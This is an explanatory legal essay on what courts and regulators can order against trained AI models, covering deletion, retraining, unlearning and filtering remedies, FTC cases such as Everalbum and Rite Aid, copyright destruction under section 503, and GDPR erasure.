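# What a court order against a trained AI model can compel

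## What a trained model is and what a court can order

In an order against a trained AI model, a court or regulator tells a developer what it must do with the model or the product built on it. So far, courts and regulators have ordered developers to delete models, stop storing protected works in them, filter their output and withdraw them from use. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms built from wrongly obtained data. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to destroy the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' biometric data.

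Courts have long issued orders about files, goods and money. A trained model is also a file, and whoever controls it can erase it. But most of the difficulty with orders against models arises because the contribution of any one photograph or book has no specific location in the file.

### How training turns data into weights

A toy example from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) has nearly everything in it. A company wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget. It picks a formula with two adjustable numbers,

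Sales = a × Advertising + b,

and starts from a guess no better than random, say a = 2 and b = 5,000. A program compares the formula's predictions with past records, measures the average squared difference between predicted and true sales, and shifts a and b to make that difference smaller. It might arrive at a = 50 and b = 7,500. These two numbers are the model's weights, and the shifting is training.

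Every past record affected the 50 a little, and nobody can point to the part of it that came from March. The formula will also predict exactly as well as before if the company shreds its sales ledger. If the company had no right to use the March data, it can leave March out and calculate the best a and b again. For a formula this small, that takes one direct calculation. No such shortcut is feasible for a neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image generators, so the developer has to go back to adjusting the weights little by little.

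A neural network is a much larger formula, with billions of weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing units and starts as a random number. A language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The Copyright Office uses the example of a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training program then changes the weights slightly to make the correct word, "people", more likely in that position, and repeats the process for the next word. Later it may reach a sentence by Lemony Snicket that begins "There are few sights sadder", and it will change many of the same weights to make "sights" more likely.

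The finished weights are the random starting numbers plus all of these small pushes, from billions or trillions of examples. Even a complete log of the pushes would not let a developer subtract Jane Austen's share, because each push's size and direction depended on where the earlier ones had left the weights. This is why *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, argues that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a database entry, which has an address that a training example lacks.

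Even so, models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which is called memorisation. Google and OpenAI told the Copyright Office that a model holds no copies, and OpenAI described the weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorisation takes place in the model itself and counts as a reproduction in copyright law. Both sides can accept the account of training above, but they disagree about whether to call a passage a copy when it is spread across many weights and the right prompt can reproduce it in full.

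The weights are also expensive to produce. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of about $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever obtains the weights can largely reproduce a model's abilities without paying for the training. If a court orders a developer to destroy only the training data, the model still works and the developer can keep selling it.

Weights can also spread beyond the company that trained them. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and other companies trained them further to make derivative models, including Perplexity's Sonar and Nvidia's Nemotron. A developer can also make a derivative model without touching the original weights, by training a new model on the old one's outputs, a method known as distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts,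 some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. An order about "the model" therefore needs to specify whether it covers derivative models and, if so, how many generations of them.

### The model and the service around it

Most people use a model only through a service, and the model's weights are one component of that service. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. The developer can also add filters that block certain requests or responses, standing instructions that the service adds to each request without showing the user, and accounts that control who has access.

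A model's surroundings affect what a court order would change. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model as two products. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, for the general public, automatically handed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and distillation to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, ran with some of the safeguards lifted. An order to strengthen Fable's filter would have changed nothing for Mythos users, whereas an order to delete the weights would have ended both products.

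An order restricting account access can also affect users it does not cover. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both products. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt technology, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both products for everyone.

The distinction between model and service is of little use to a court when the model's weights are open. People who have downloaded the weights can run them on their own machines, with any filters they like or none, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

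### The kinds of order

The details of what a court can order differ between countries. The US federal rules, collected in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, are a convenient example.

An interim injunction preserves the existing situation while a case is pending. In an emergency, a US court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order expires within 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. A preliminary injunction can last until judgment, but the court must notify the defendant first. The claimant must show that it will probably win and will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, and the court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. The claimant must also put up security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrong, which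 could be a very large sum for a model with millions of paying users.

A court can grant a final injunction only after the claimant has won, and the claimant must still show that its injury is irreparable, that damages are inadequate, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. Any US injunction, interim or final, must describe in reasonable detail the acts it forbids or requires, without referring to another document. An order to "remove the claimant's works from the model" may not meet that standard, because it names a result without specifying what the engineers must do.

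Both kinds of injunction bind the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone acting in concert with them, provided they have actual notice. The US Supreme Court held in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), reproduced by OpenJurist, that a court may not make an injunction so broad that it punishes people who act independently and whose rights no court has judged. According to LexPlug's brief of *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc*, a 1998 New York case, a publisher had already shipped nearly 6,000 copies of a book about Star Trek to distributors and shops. A later injunction against the publisher did not reach buyers whose purchases were already complete. Someone who downloaded a model before the order, and who has no other tie to the developer, seems to be in much the same position as those buyers.

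A consent order rests on agreement. In a typical example, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The order binds the company, its successors, its officers and employees, and others in active concert with them who have actual notice. It lasts at least 20 years, with civil penalties for each violation. A consent order can also reach outsiders indirectly. In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC made the company instruct third parties that had received the disputed data to delete models trained on it, as Margot Kaminski notes in a 2025 review for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. The drawback is that agreement leaves the law untested. In 2025, Wilf-Townsend found no statute specific to model deletion and no court that had ruled on it.

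Some regulators can issue orders that take effect without a judge's approval and are reviewed by courts only afterwards. Such an order binds anyone the statute lets the regulator address, which can be a whole class. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order bound every US operator of the aircraft and everyone flying one in US airspace. The EU's AI Act gives European authorities comparable powers to order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems. The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 was also an agency order, though the department never published it and did not state its legal basis.

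Courts enforce injunctions through contempt. A court can fine or detain a person who disobeys, and under the federal rules it can also appoint somebody else to perform the required act at the disobedient party's expense. Only those bound by the order can be in contempt of it, and its wording matters a great deal. In Epic Games' dispute with Apple, a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them. The trial court held Apple in contempt and the appeals court agreed, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt of an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't address what the company did. The answer matters to AI developers because an order about a model will nearly always leave technical choices to the company carrying it out.

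### Three tests, and four ways to check

An order against a model can fail any of three tests: authority (whether the court may issue it), feasibility (whether the developer can carry it out) and verification (whether anyone can tell if the developer did). Passing one test is little evidence that the order will pass the others.

Deleting a model outright takes no special technique, so feasibility is rarely the problem. The authority to order deletion is more contested. US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies, while the FTC has relied on general powers to grant fair relief. Verifying the deletion is harder still, since weights are easy to copy. A court might well have the authority to order one novelist's books removed from an existing model, but Bogen and colleagues know of only one removal method that works for any model, which is to train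 a new one on data without the books, often at prohibitive cost. A filter is cheap to install, and an outsider with an account can at least test it.

Four kinds of evidence can help verify compliance, and orders tend to rely on the weakest, a sworn statement. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and confirm this in writing under penalty of perjury. The threat of prosecution deters a signatory from lying only if someone could discover the lie. Perez points out that an outside observer cannot readily confirm a deletion, and that further training can make a derivative model hard to recognise.

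Testing behaviour means asking the model questions and checking its answers. For dangerous knowledge, researchers often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and compare scores before and after the developer changes the model. Such tests can mislead in both directions. A model that fails to answer may still contain the information and produce it in response to a better prompt. A model may also output a phone number it never saw, based on what it has learned about phone numbers in general, so a suspicious output does not prove that the developer cheated.

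Records are a better guide to what a developer did, including which data went into a training run, when the run took place, and who deleted which files. The Everalbum order requires the company to keep all records needed to demonstrate full compliance and to produce them within ten days of a written request. It also lets FTC staff interview employees who agree to be interviewed. But the company writes its own records, so a copy that nobody logged will not appear in them.

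An inspector with access to the model's files could also examine the weights to establish whether the model now in service is the same as the old one, which is useful to know after an order to retrain. Inspectors cannot currently tell from the weights whether the model contains a given book, because the numbers are not directly interpretable. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) starts from the fact that users lack access to the weights, and models a regulator that audits developers' unlearning and penalises those that fall short. Such audits would presumably combine records, behaviour and weights, which seems more promising than using any one of them alone.

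### The remedies and where the views part

Six remedies recur in the orders and in the proposals for new ones. They differ first of all in what they act on.

| Remedy | Object it acts on | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | The developer's copies of the weights, and sometimes derivative models | Copies in other hands |
| Retrain from scratch | The training data, and through it a new set of weights | The old weights, unless the order also covers them |
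| Unlearn | The existing weights | Possibly traces of the data |
| Filter | The software around the model | The weights, unchanged |
| Pay | The developer's money | The model and the service |
| Withdraw from use | Access to the model | The weights, on the developer's machines |

Some writers would have courts scale the remedy to the case. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), for instance, proposes a narrow injunction where the unlawful material affects only part of a model, a continuing royalty where a permanent injunction would be disproportionate, and destruction only in exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement. Others defend a single remedy. These writers disagree partly about fairness, but much of their disagreement is about five questions of fact and law.

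1. What do the weights contain? If they hold copies of protected works, a court can treat the file itself as unlawful. If they hold only statistics, the natural target is the output. A Munich court's ruling against Suno, a company whose model generates music, belongs to this dispute.

2. Can a developer show that it has removed data from the weights? Unlearning is attractive mainly because it costs less than retraining, and a court needs some reason to believe that it worked.

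3. Can anyone check that a developer has deleted a model? Showing that a file exists takes one copy. Showing that no copy exists anywhere is another matter.

4. How far can a court enforce its order? Downloaded weights, derivative models in the hands of strangers and developers in other countries all strain the rules about who is bound.

5. Can an order remove a capability? A claimant can list the photographs or songs at issue, and a developer can leave them out of the next training run. Nobody can draw up the same list for the knowledge of how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from thousands of harmless chemistry texts.

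## The case for destroying a model built on unlawfully used data

If a regulator makes a company delete data that it had no right to train on, the company loses something it has mostly finished using and keeps a working model to sell. People who want the model destroyed too argue that deleting only the data lets the company keep what it gained from its wrongdoing, and that other companies will see that it did.

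Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued in a 2021 article, *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with them. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model's functions derive from the data that went into it, so fully removing the data requires removing the model too. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* contrasts the Everalbum settlement with earlier FTC settlements that did not make companies forfeit their algorithms. Slaughter's fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra called the change an "important course correction".

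### Gains, head starts and deterrence

Four researchers in Japan have worked the argument out at length for copyright. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, begin with timing. Infringement is complete at the moment of copying, they argue, just as a theft is complete when the thief has the goods, and giving the goods back doesn't undo it. They then grant the engineers everything. Suppose a developer alters its model so well that, for every input x and output y,

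P*(y | x) = P(y | x; retrained model).

Here P* is the altered model's probability of producing y, and the right-hand side is the same probability for a model the developer retrained from scratch without the disputed works. Nobody could tell the two models apart by their outputs. The developer would still be liable, because it copied the works to train the first model.

That is plausible as far as liability goes, but it doesn't settle the remedy. Courts routinely award damages for completed wrongs, and the paper accepts that a later fix may reduce what the developer owes. The case for destruction therefore also depends on what the developer gained.

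Utsunomiya and colleagues count two kinds of gain. One is avoided cost, meaning what the developer would have spent to obtain the same material lawfully, which can far exceed the retail price of the books. The other is a head start. In a 1990 trade secrets case, *Integrated Cash Management Services v. Digital Transactions*, a US appeals court accepted that an injunction could cancel the lead a company had gained by misusing another's secrets. An AI developer that trains on unlawful data also reaches the market sooner, and deleting the source files afterwards doesn't remove that lead.

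The deterrence argument builds on these gains, and a little algebra makes it easier to assess. Let L be the price of a licence for the data, p the chance that a regulator catches a company that takes the data without one, F the penalty, and V the value of the finished model. If the company keeps the model either way, taking the data is cheaper whenever

pF < L.

If a company that gets caught also loses the model, taking the data is cheaper only when

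p(F + V) < L.

Suppose the licence costs $10 million, the penalty is $5 million, the chance of detection is one half and the model is worth $100 million. The expected cost of taking the data is $2.5 million if the court can only impose the penalty, and $52.5 million if it can also order the model destroyed.

But a penalty of $25 million would also have made the licence the cheaper choice. Deterrence therefore requires a large enough loss, but not necessarily the loss of the model. Destruction is more practical in one respect, because the loss grows with the model's value and nobody has to estimate how much the data contributed. Critics call the remedy disproportionate for much the same reason, since a company could lose an entire model over a small part of its training data.

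The FTC had few alternatives to ordering deletion. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and its order against Everalbum includes no payment. Without the deletion clause, Everalbum would have had to change its practices but would have lost little.

Destruction doesn't recover the whole gain either. The company keeps the revenue it has earned, its customers, and whatever its engineers learned. Three of the FTC's orders go further and forbid the company to benefit from the data. Nobody has tested how far such a ban extends, and it is hard to see how a regulator could apply it to what engineers learned.

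Another weakness of the copyright version is its premise that training on works without permission infringes copyright. Utsunomiya and colleagues defend this premise against the comparison with Google Books, where a court allowed mass copying for a search index. They reply that the index sent readers to the books, whereas a generative model competes with them, and that developers can now buy licences for training. They also cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case in which the judge refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. In the same ruling, however, he held that training on books was fair use. If other courts agree, a claimant could challenge how a developer acquired its books but would struggle to show that the model was the product of unlawful training. The FTC's cases avoid this problem because they rest on deception, unfairness and children's privacy, to which fair use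 is no defence.

Even Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest a milder remedy than retraining from scratch. They propose that developers save the weights frequently during training. If a source later turned out to be unauthorised, the developer would return to the last version saved before the model trained on it and continue from there on clean data. This would work well for a source that entered training late. But developers usually shuffle their training data, so a disputed source may appear within the first hours, in which case the last clean version is close to the random starting point.

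### What the FTC ordered in seven cases

Seven FTC cases between 2019 and 2024 make up most of the record on model deletion, although one of them, Alexa, did not require the company to delete its existing models.

| Case | Alleged wrong | What had to go | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Took Facebook users' data through an app that falsely promised to collect nothing identifiable | The data and all work product from them, including "any algorithms or equations" | 10 days | Sworn statement within 30 days |
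| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had left | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with app users' biometric information | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data without the required notice and parental consent | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with data from children on the Kurbo programme | 90 days | Sworn statement |
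| Ring (2023) | Let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos | Models "identified or reasonably identifiable" as coming from videos that staff had annotated | 90 days, unless "technically infeasible" | Sworn statement, with reasons for any exception |
| Alexa (2023) | Kept children's voice recordings and failed to delete all of them on request | Recordings and other personal data, but no existing model | 90 days after Amazon identifies a child's profile as inactive | No sworn statement in the deletion clauses |
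| Edmodo (2023) | Collected pupils' data without valid consent from parents or schools | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with those data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Used unreliable face recognition to pick out suspected shoplifters | Shoppers' images and any "data, models, or algorithms derived" from them | 45 days | Sworn statement, plus any confirmations from third parties |

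The FTC established the remedy in an uncontested case against Cambridge Analytica. The company filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, more than a year before the FTC issued its complaint, and never answered it. The FTC explained in its opinion that its rules therefore allowed it to treat the allegations as true and decide the case.

According to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), some 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, and through them Cambridge Analytica obtained data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. The company used personal data to profile voters and target advertising.

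The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, issued in November 2019, is broader than most of its successors. It covers anything that originated "in whole or in part" from the data, which would include a spreadsheet of voter scores as well as the equation behind the scores. The order permanently forbids the company to disclose, use, sell or benefit from any of this material. It also gave the company ten days to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from them. If the UK's data protection regulator held some of the data, the company had ten days from their return to delete them. But a bankrupt company had no reason to contest these terms, so the order is weak evidence that they would survive a challenge.

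### The Everalbum order, clause by clause

Everalbum was a better test of the principle because it had a commercial model to lose. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on technology law, the company used photos from its consumer app, Ever, to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses, first as Ever AI and later as Paravision. The FTC alleged that the company had also told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned on a feature called Friends, even though it was on by default.

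The key term in the FTC's order is "Affected Work Product", which means "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information that the company collected from Ever's users. Biometric information includes ordinary photographs of faces.

The words "in part" in the definition of Affected Work Product set no minimum, so the whole model is covered even if only 1% of its training photos came from Ever. The definition also has no exception for consent. Everalbum could keep a face embedding, the string of numbers computed from a picture of someone's face, if that person gave express consent within 90 days, but it had to delete a model even if every user consented. The definition doesn't mention a second model trained on the first one's outputs. The FTC could argue that such a model was developed "in part" using the photos, but the company could reply that its engineers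 never used the photos to build it.

The first provision forbids Everalbum from misrepresenting how it collects, uses or deletes personal information. The second requires the company to state its purposes separately from its privacy policy and get a person's express consent before using their biometric information to train a face-recognition model. Products that it offers only outside the United States are exempt. Although the order took away Everalbum's models, the company could therefore go back into the same business the next day with photographs from people who had agreed.

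The third provision orders the deletions in two stages. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete the remaining face embeddings and all Affected Work Product. It had to provide a separate sworn statement for each stage.

As an exception, the company may keep anything that a government agency requests or that the law requires it to preserve, including evidence for a pending lawsuit. It must describe in detail what it is keeping and who requires it. Within 30 days after the duty to keep the material ends, it must swear that it has deleted it. Such an exception is hard to avoid, because destroying a model can also destroy the evidence of how the company built it. But a company with a long-running lawsuit could lawfully store a model it has been ordered to destroy for years.

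The remaining provisions concern supervision. For ten years Everalbum must give a copy of the order to its directors and the relevant managers, and it must report any sale, merger or bankruptcy filing within 14 days. It must submit a full compliance report to the FTC after the first year. FTC staff may pose as customers or suppliers, which could reveal that the company was still selling an old model but not that it had one in storage. The order does not provide for an inspection of the company's servers, so the FTC relies on the company's sworn statement that the deletion took place.

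### How the remedy spread and where it softened

The clause began to turn into standard wording with the FTC's settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies ran a weight-management programme for teenagers and children as young as eight, and agreed to pay $1.5 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* notes that the FTC had never used the remedy in a case under COPPA, the US children's online privacy law. An article from the law firm Wiley, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), quotes the definition of Affected Work Product, which follows Everalbum's almost word for word. The settlement also forbids the companies to benefit from the children's data, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel.

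WW may not have had any models to delete. JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* found no indication that any algorithm fell under the clause. In Everalbum the FTC had removed a known product, but in WW's case it seems to have added the clause in case such an algorithm existed.

Edmodo, an online platform for schools, is a similar case. The deletion clause in the U.S. District Court's *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023) is narrower than Everalbum's because it covers only models built with data that the company collected without permission from a parent or school. A separate clause forbids Edmodo to benefit from the children's data without that permission. The court also set a $6 million penalty but suspended it based on the company's sworn financial statements. Loeb & Loeb's *What EdTech Companies Can Learn From the FTC's Action Against Edmodo* (2023) points out that Edmodo had already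 stopped operating, and treats the order mainly as a message to the rest of the industry.

Ring, a home security camera company owned by Amazon, received milder terms. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring*, the FTC alleged that thousands of employees and contractors had unrestricted access to videos from places like customers' bedrooms and bathrooms. The FTC announced in its public summary that Ring would have to delete "any work products it derived from these videos".

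The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) is more lenient than that. It covers only models that Ring has identified, or could reasonably identify, as coming from the review and annotation of videos recorded before March 2018. A company with poor records of what went into each model would have less to delete. Ring could also keep a model if its chief executive swore that deletion was "technically infeasible" and explained why. Since anyone who controls a file can erase it, the exception was presumably meant for models that Ring had built into larger systems, and it gives companies some reason to build models in that way.

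Amazon's settlement over its Alexa voice assistant was announced on 31 May 2023, the same day as Ring's. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023), Bedoya, joined by Slaughter and the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wrote that the allegations should set off alarms. The three commissioners also warned companies racing to train AI models that "Machine learning is no excuse", according to Fortune's *Amazon's Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons for the whole tech* (2023).

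The terms were much milder than the warning. The U.S. District Court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) defines "Data Product" very broadly, including any model developed using Alexa recordings. But it only forbids Amazon from using deleted data to create or improve such products in future. It explicitly allows Amazon to keep using every Data Product it made before the deletion. Slaughter supported the settlement, even though this outcome goes against her principle.

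The Rite Aid order applied the remedy in a case about using a system on shoppers. The FTC did not accuse the pharmacy chain of training one on their faces. It alleged that between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid's stores used an often inaccurate face-recognition database to identify suspected shoplifters. According to The Record, the company made employees follow and sometimes humiliate people the system had wrongly identified. The FTC later summarised its complaint as alleging that Rite Aid had deployed the technology without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and had also broken an earlier order on data security.

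The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Rite Aid to delete shoppers' photos and videos and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify the third parties, other than government bodies, that had received this material, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation. It had to forward any replies to the FTC, but the order gives the company no way to make a third party comply.

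The order requires deletion and also bans Rite Aid from using face recognition, directly or through an intermediary, in its shops and pharmacies and on its online retail platforms for five years. The ban probably matters more, because deleting the old images would not stop the company from buying another face-recognition system. After the five years, Rite Aid must test any new system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, and must stop using it if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the matches are likely to be accurate.

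The deterrence argument explains the Everalbum order well, because the company had turned its users' photos into a product and the order took that product away. It is a rather poor explanation of the Rite Aid order, since Rite Aid had no obvious gain of that kind to give up. That order makes more sense as a way to stop a harmful practice, with deletion required to keep the company from resuming it.

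Across the seven cases, most of the strict clauses applied to companies that had little to lose. Cambridge Analytica and Edmodo had collapsed or closed, Everalbum had shut down the Ever app, and Rite Aid was in bankruptcy proceedings. WW was still operating but may have had no models to delete. Amazon, which had a lot to lose, obtained an exception in one case and kept its existing models in the other. Seven cases are too few to show that bargaining power was the reason. Alexa's models were presumably also trained on recordings from many adults who had no complaint, which would have made deletion harder to justify.

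It is unclear whether the FTC has issued a new model deletion order in 2025 or 2026. Khan left the commission in early 2025, and President Trump removed Slaughter and Bedoya that March. Their departures did not necessarily end the practice, since the Cambridge Analytica order and the Everalbum settlement both came under a Republican chairman, Joseph Simons. Deletion clauses are also easy to miss, as Rite Aid's is on page 13 of a 138-page court filing.

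### Orders abroad and the models so far

The clearest foreign example comes from South Korea, where the Personal Information Protection Commission found in January 2025 that Kakao Pay, a mobile payment service, had passed data on about 40 million users to the Chinese payment company Alipay without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model for Apple that scored how likely each customer was to have too little money for a charge. The data included people who had never used Kakao Pay to pay Apple. The commission fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

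This order fits the argument from gain better than several of the FTC's do. The regulator had identified a particular model, knew which data had gone into it, and directed the order at Alipay, which held the model, even though another company had sent the data. It did not need Alipay's agreement to impose the order. European regulators have more often restricted a service than ordered a company to destroy the model behind it. Italy's data protection authority, for example, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 but did not order OpenAI to destroy the model's weights.

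As far as anyone can tell, the models in these cases are all narrow ones, such as Everalbum's face recognition, Cambridge Analytica's equations for profiling voters, and Alipay's credit score. The deletion clauses describe models only by the data behind them, with no names, numbers or sizes, so the public cannot tell how many models the companies destroyed or whether WW and Edmodo destroyed any. None of the orders covers a large general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT. A company can train a replacement face-recognition model on lawfully obtained photographs at moderate cost. No regulator has yet had to decide whether to apply the same clause to a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that millions of people use every day.

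### Destruction under copyright law

Copyright owners can seek destruction without the FTC. Under section 503 of US copyright law (Title 17 of the US Code), a court can order the destruction of all copies that someone made or used in violation of the owner's rights. It can do this only as part of a final judgment, but it can impound the copies while the case is pending. The section also covers plates, moulds, masters, film negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce such copies.

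A claimant could bring weights under this section in two ways. The direct way is to argue that the weights are themselves a copy. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that weights meet both conditions, because they sit on a disk as a stable file and because the right technique can extract protected text from them, even if a filter hides that text from ordinary users. They rely on *Micro Star v. FormGen*, a 1998 case about files of level data for a computer game. On their reading, the court treated the files as infringing because the files gave a machine instructions for recreating protected work. The argument covers only works that someone can recover from the weights, which may be a small share of those in the training data.

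The other way is to treat the weights as an article for making copies, like a printing plate. The claimant would then need to show only that the model can produce infringing copies, not that it contains them. But unlike a plate for a pirated novel, a language model that can reproduce a chapter has other uses, such as drafting letters and writing code. A judge can take those uses into account, because under Section 503 a court "may" order destruction "or other reasonable disposition". Even a claimant who wins on every point therefore has no right to have the weights erased.

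When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its complaint called for the destruction, under section 503, of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. No US court appears to have applied the section to model weights. Wilf-Townsend had found no ruling on model deletion by 2025. Such a ruling would have helped Utsunomiya and colleagues in April 2026, but they cite the Everalbum settlement as their precedent for extending a remedy to the model itself. When Anthropic settled with the plaintiffs in *Bartz* for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but no models.

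## The case for removing the data's influence and keeping the model

A deletion clause like Everalbum's covers the whole model, however little of the training data is in dispute. People who favour a narrower remedy would require the developer to produce the model it would have had without the disputed data. The claimant's data would then contribute nothing to the product, but the developer would keep what it had built from everyone else's data, and its customers would keep the service.

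Courts often try to put an injured party back where they would have been without the wrong, and removing the data's influence applies the same idea to a model. The argument gets stronger as the training set grows. If a novelist objects to the use of her book in a model trained on 100,000 books, destroying the model gives her little more than removing her book's influence would, and it also destroys what the model learned from the other 99,999. A court can deal with the original infringement separately, through damages or a fine.

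### The right to erasure in European law

This view has its clearest legal basis in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 gives six grounds on which people can make an organisation erase their personal data, and five exceptions (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026, *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*). One ground is that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Another is that the person objects and the organisation has no overriding legitimate reason to continue processing the data. The exceptions include freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims.

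Article 17 doesn't mention AI models, so Ireland's data protection regulator asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators agree on common positions. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) gave examples of what a regulator may do about a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. It may fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. Where partial erasure is impossible, the regulator may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate.

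The EDPB does not include retraining in its examples, but mentions it immediately afterwards as something a regulator may consider when deciding whether a measure is proportionate. A developer that offers to retrain therefore has a good argument against losing its model. Regulators may also weigh the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. A very high retraining cost may discourage a regulator from ordering retraining, but it also removes the developer's main alternative to erasure.

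Regulators can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it. When a different company runs the model, regulators should consider whether that company properly checked how the developer obtained the data. If a model is anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the EDPB holds that the earlier unlawful processing should not affect its later use. Everalbum could not have used that defence, because the FTC's clause depends on how the company made a model, not on what the model still contains.

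*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, calls retraining the most effective way to erase or correct data in a model, and accepts output filters where retraining is disproportionate. A developer may retrain periodically to deal with many requests at once. It normally has one month to answer a request and can extend this by two months. If the next retraining is further off, the developer can filter the output in the meantime. After retraining, it must supply the new version to its customers, if necessary with a contract that forbids them to use the old one.

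Two of CNIL's examples show when a developer must act on personal data in a trained model. In one, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that correctly describes what public figures do. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the other, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim. The developer must in principle find a solution, even though the customer never objected to being in the training data.

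This balancing fits cases where a person objects to lawful processing, because that ground includes a balancing test. It is harder to justify where the developer processed the data unlawfully, because that ground has no such test and none of the five exceptions concerns cost.

Neither regulator treats unlearning as an alternative that is ready to use. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a consultation draft from July 2026, state that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. In a passage on sensitive data such as health records, they add that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if the algorithms can one day guarantee deletion.

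### What regulators have done so far

No regulator appears to have ordered a developer to retrain or unlearn a general-purpose model. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), Europe's only final decision on ChatGPT's launch period came from Italy, which fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and told it to run a public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. Ireland's regulator had more success restricting future training. Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train its chatbot, Grok.

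In May 2026, Canada's privacy regulators reported that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three of the four offices found that it had lacked valid consent. OpenAI told them that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). When someone asks for deletion, OpenAI blocks the person's details from ChatGPT's output and filters them from future training data. It does so only if it can verify that the details belong to that person alone, which is often impossible for someone with a common name.

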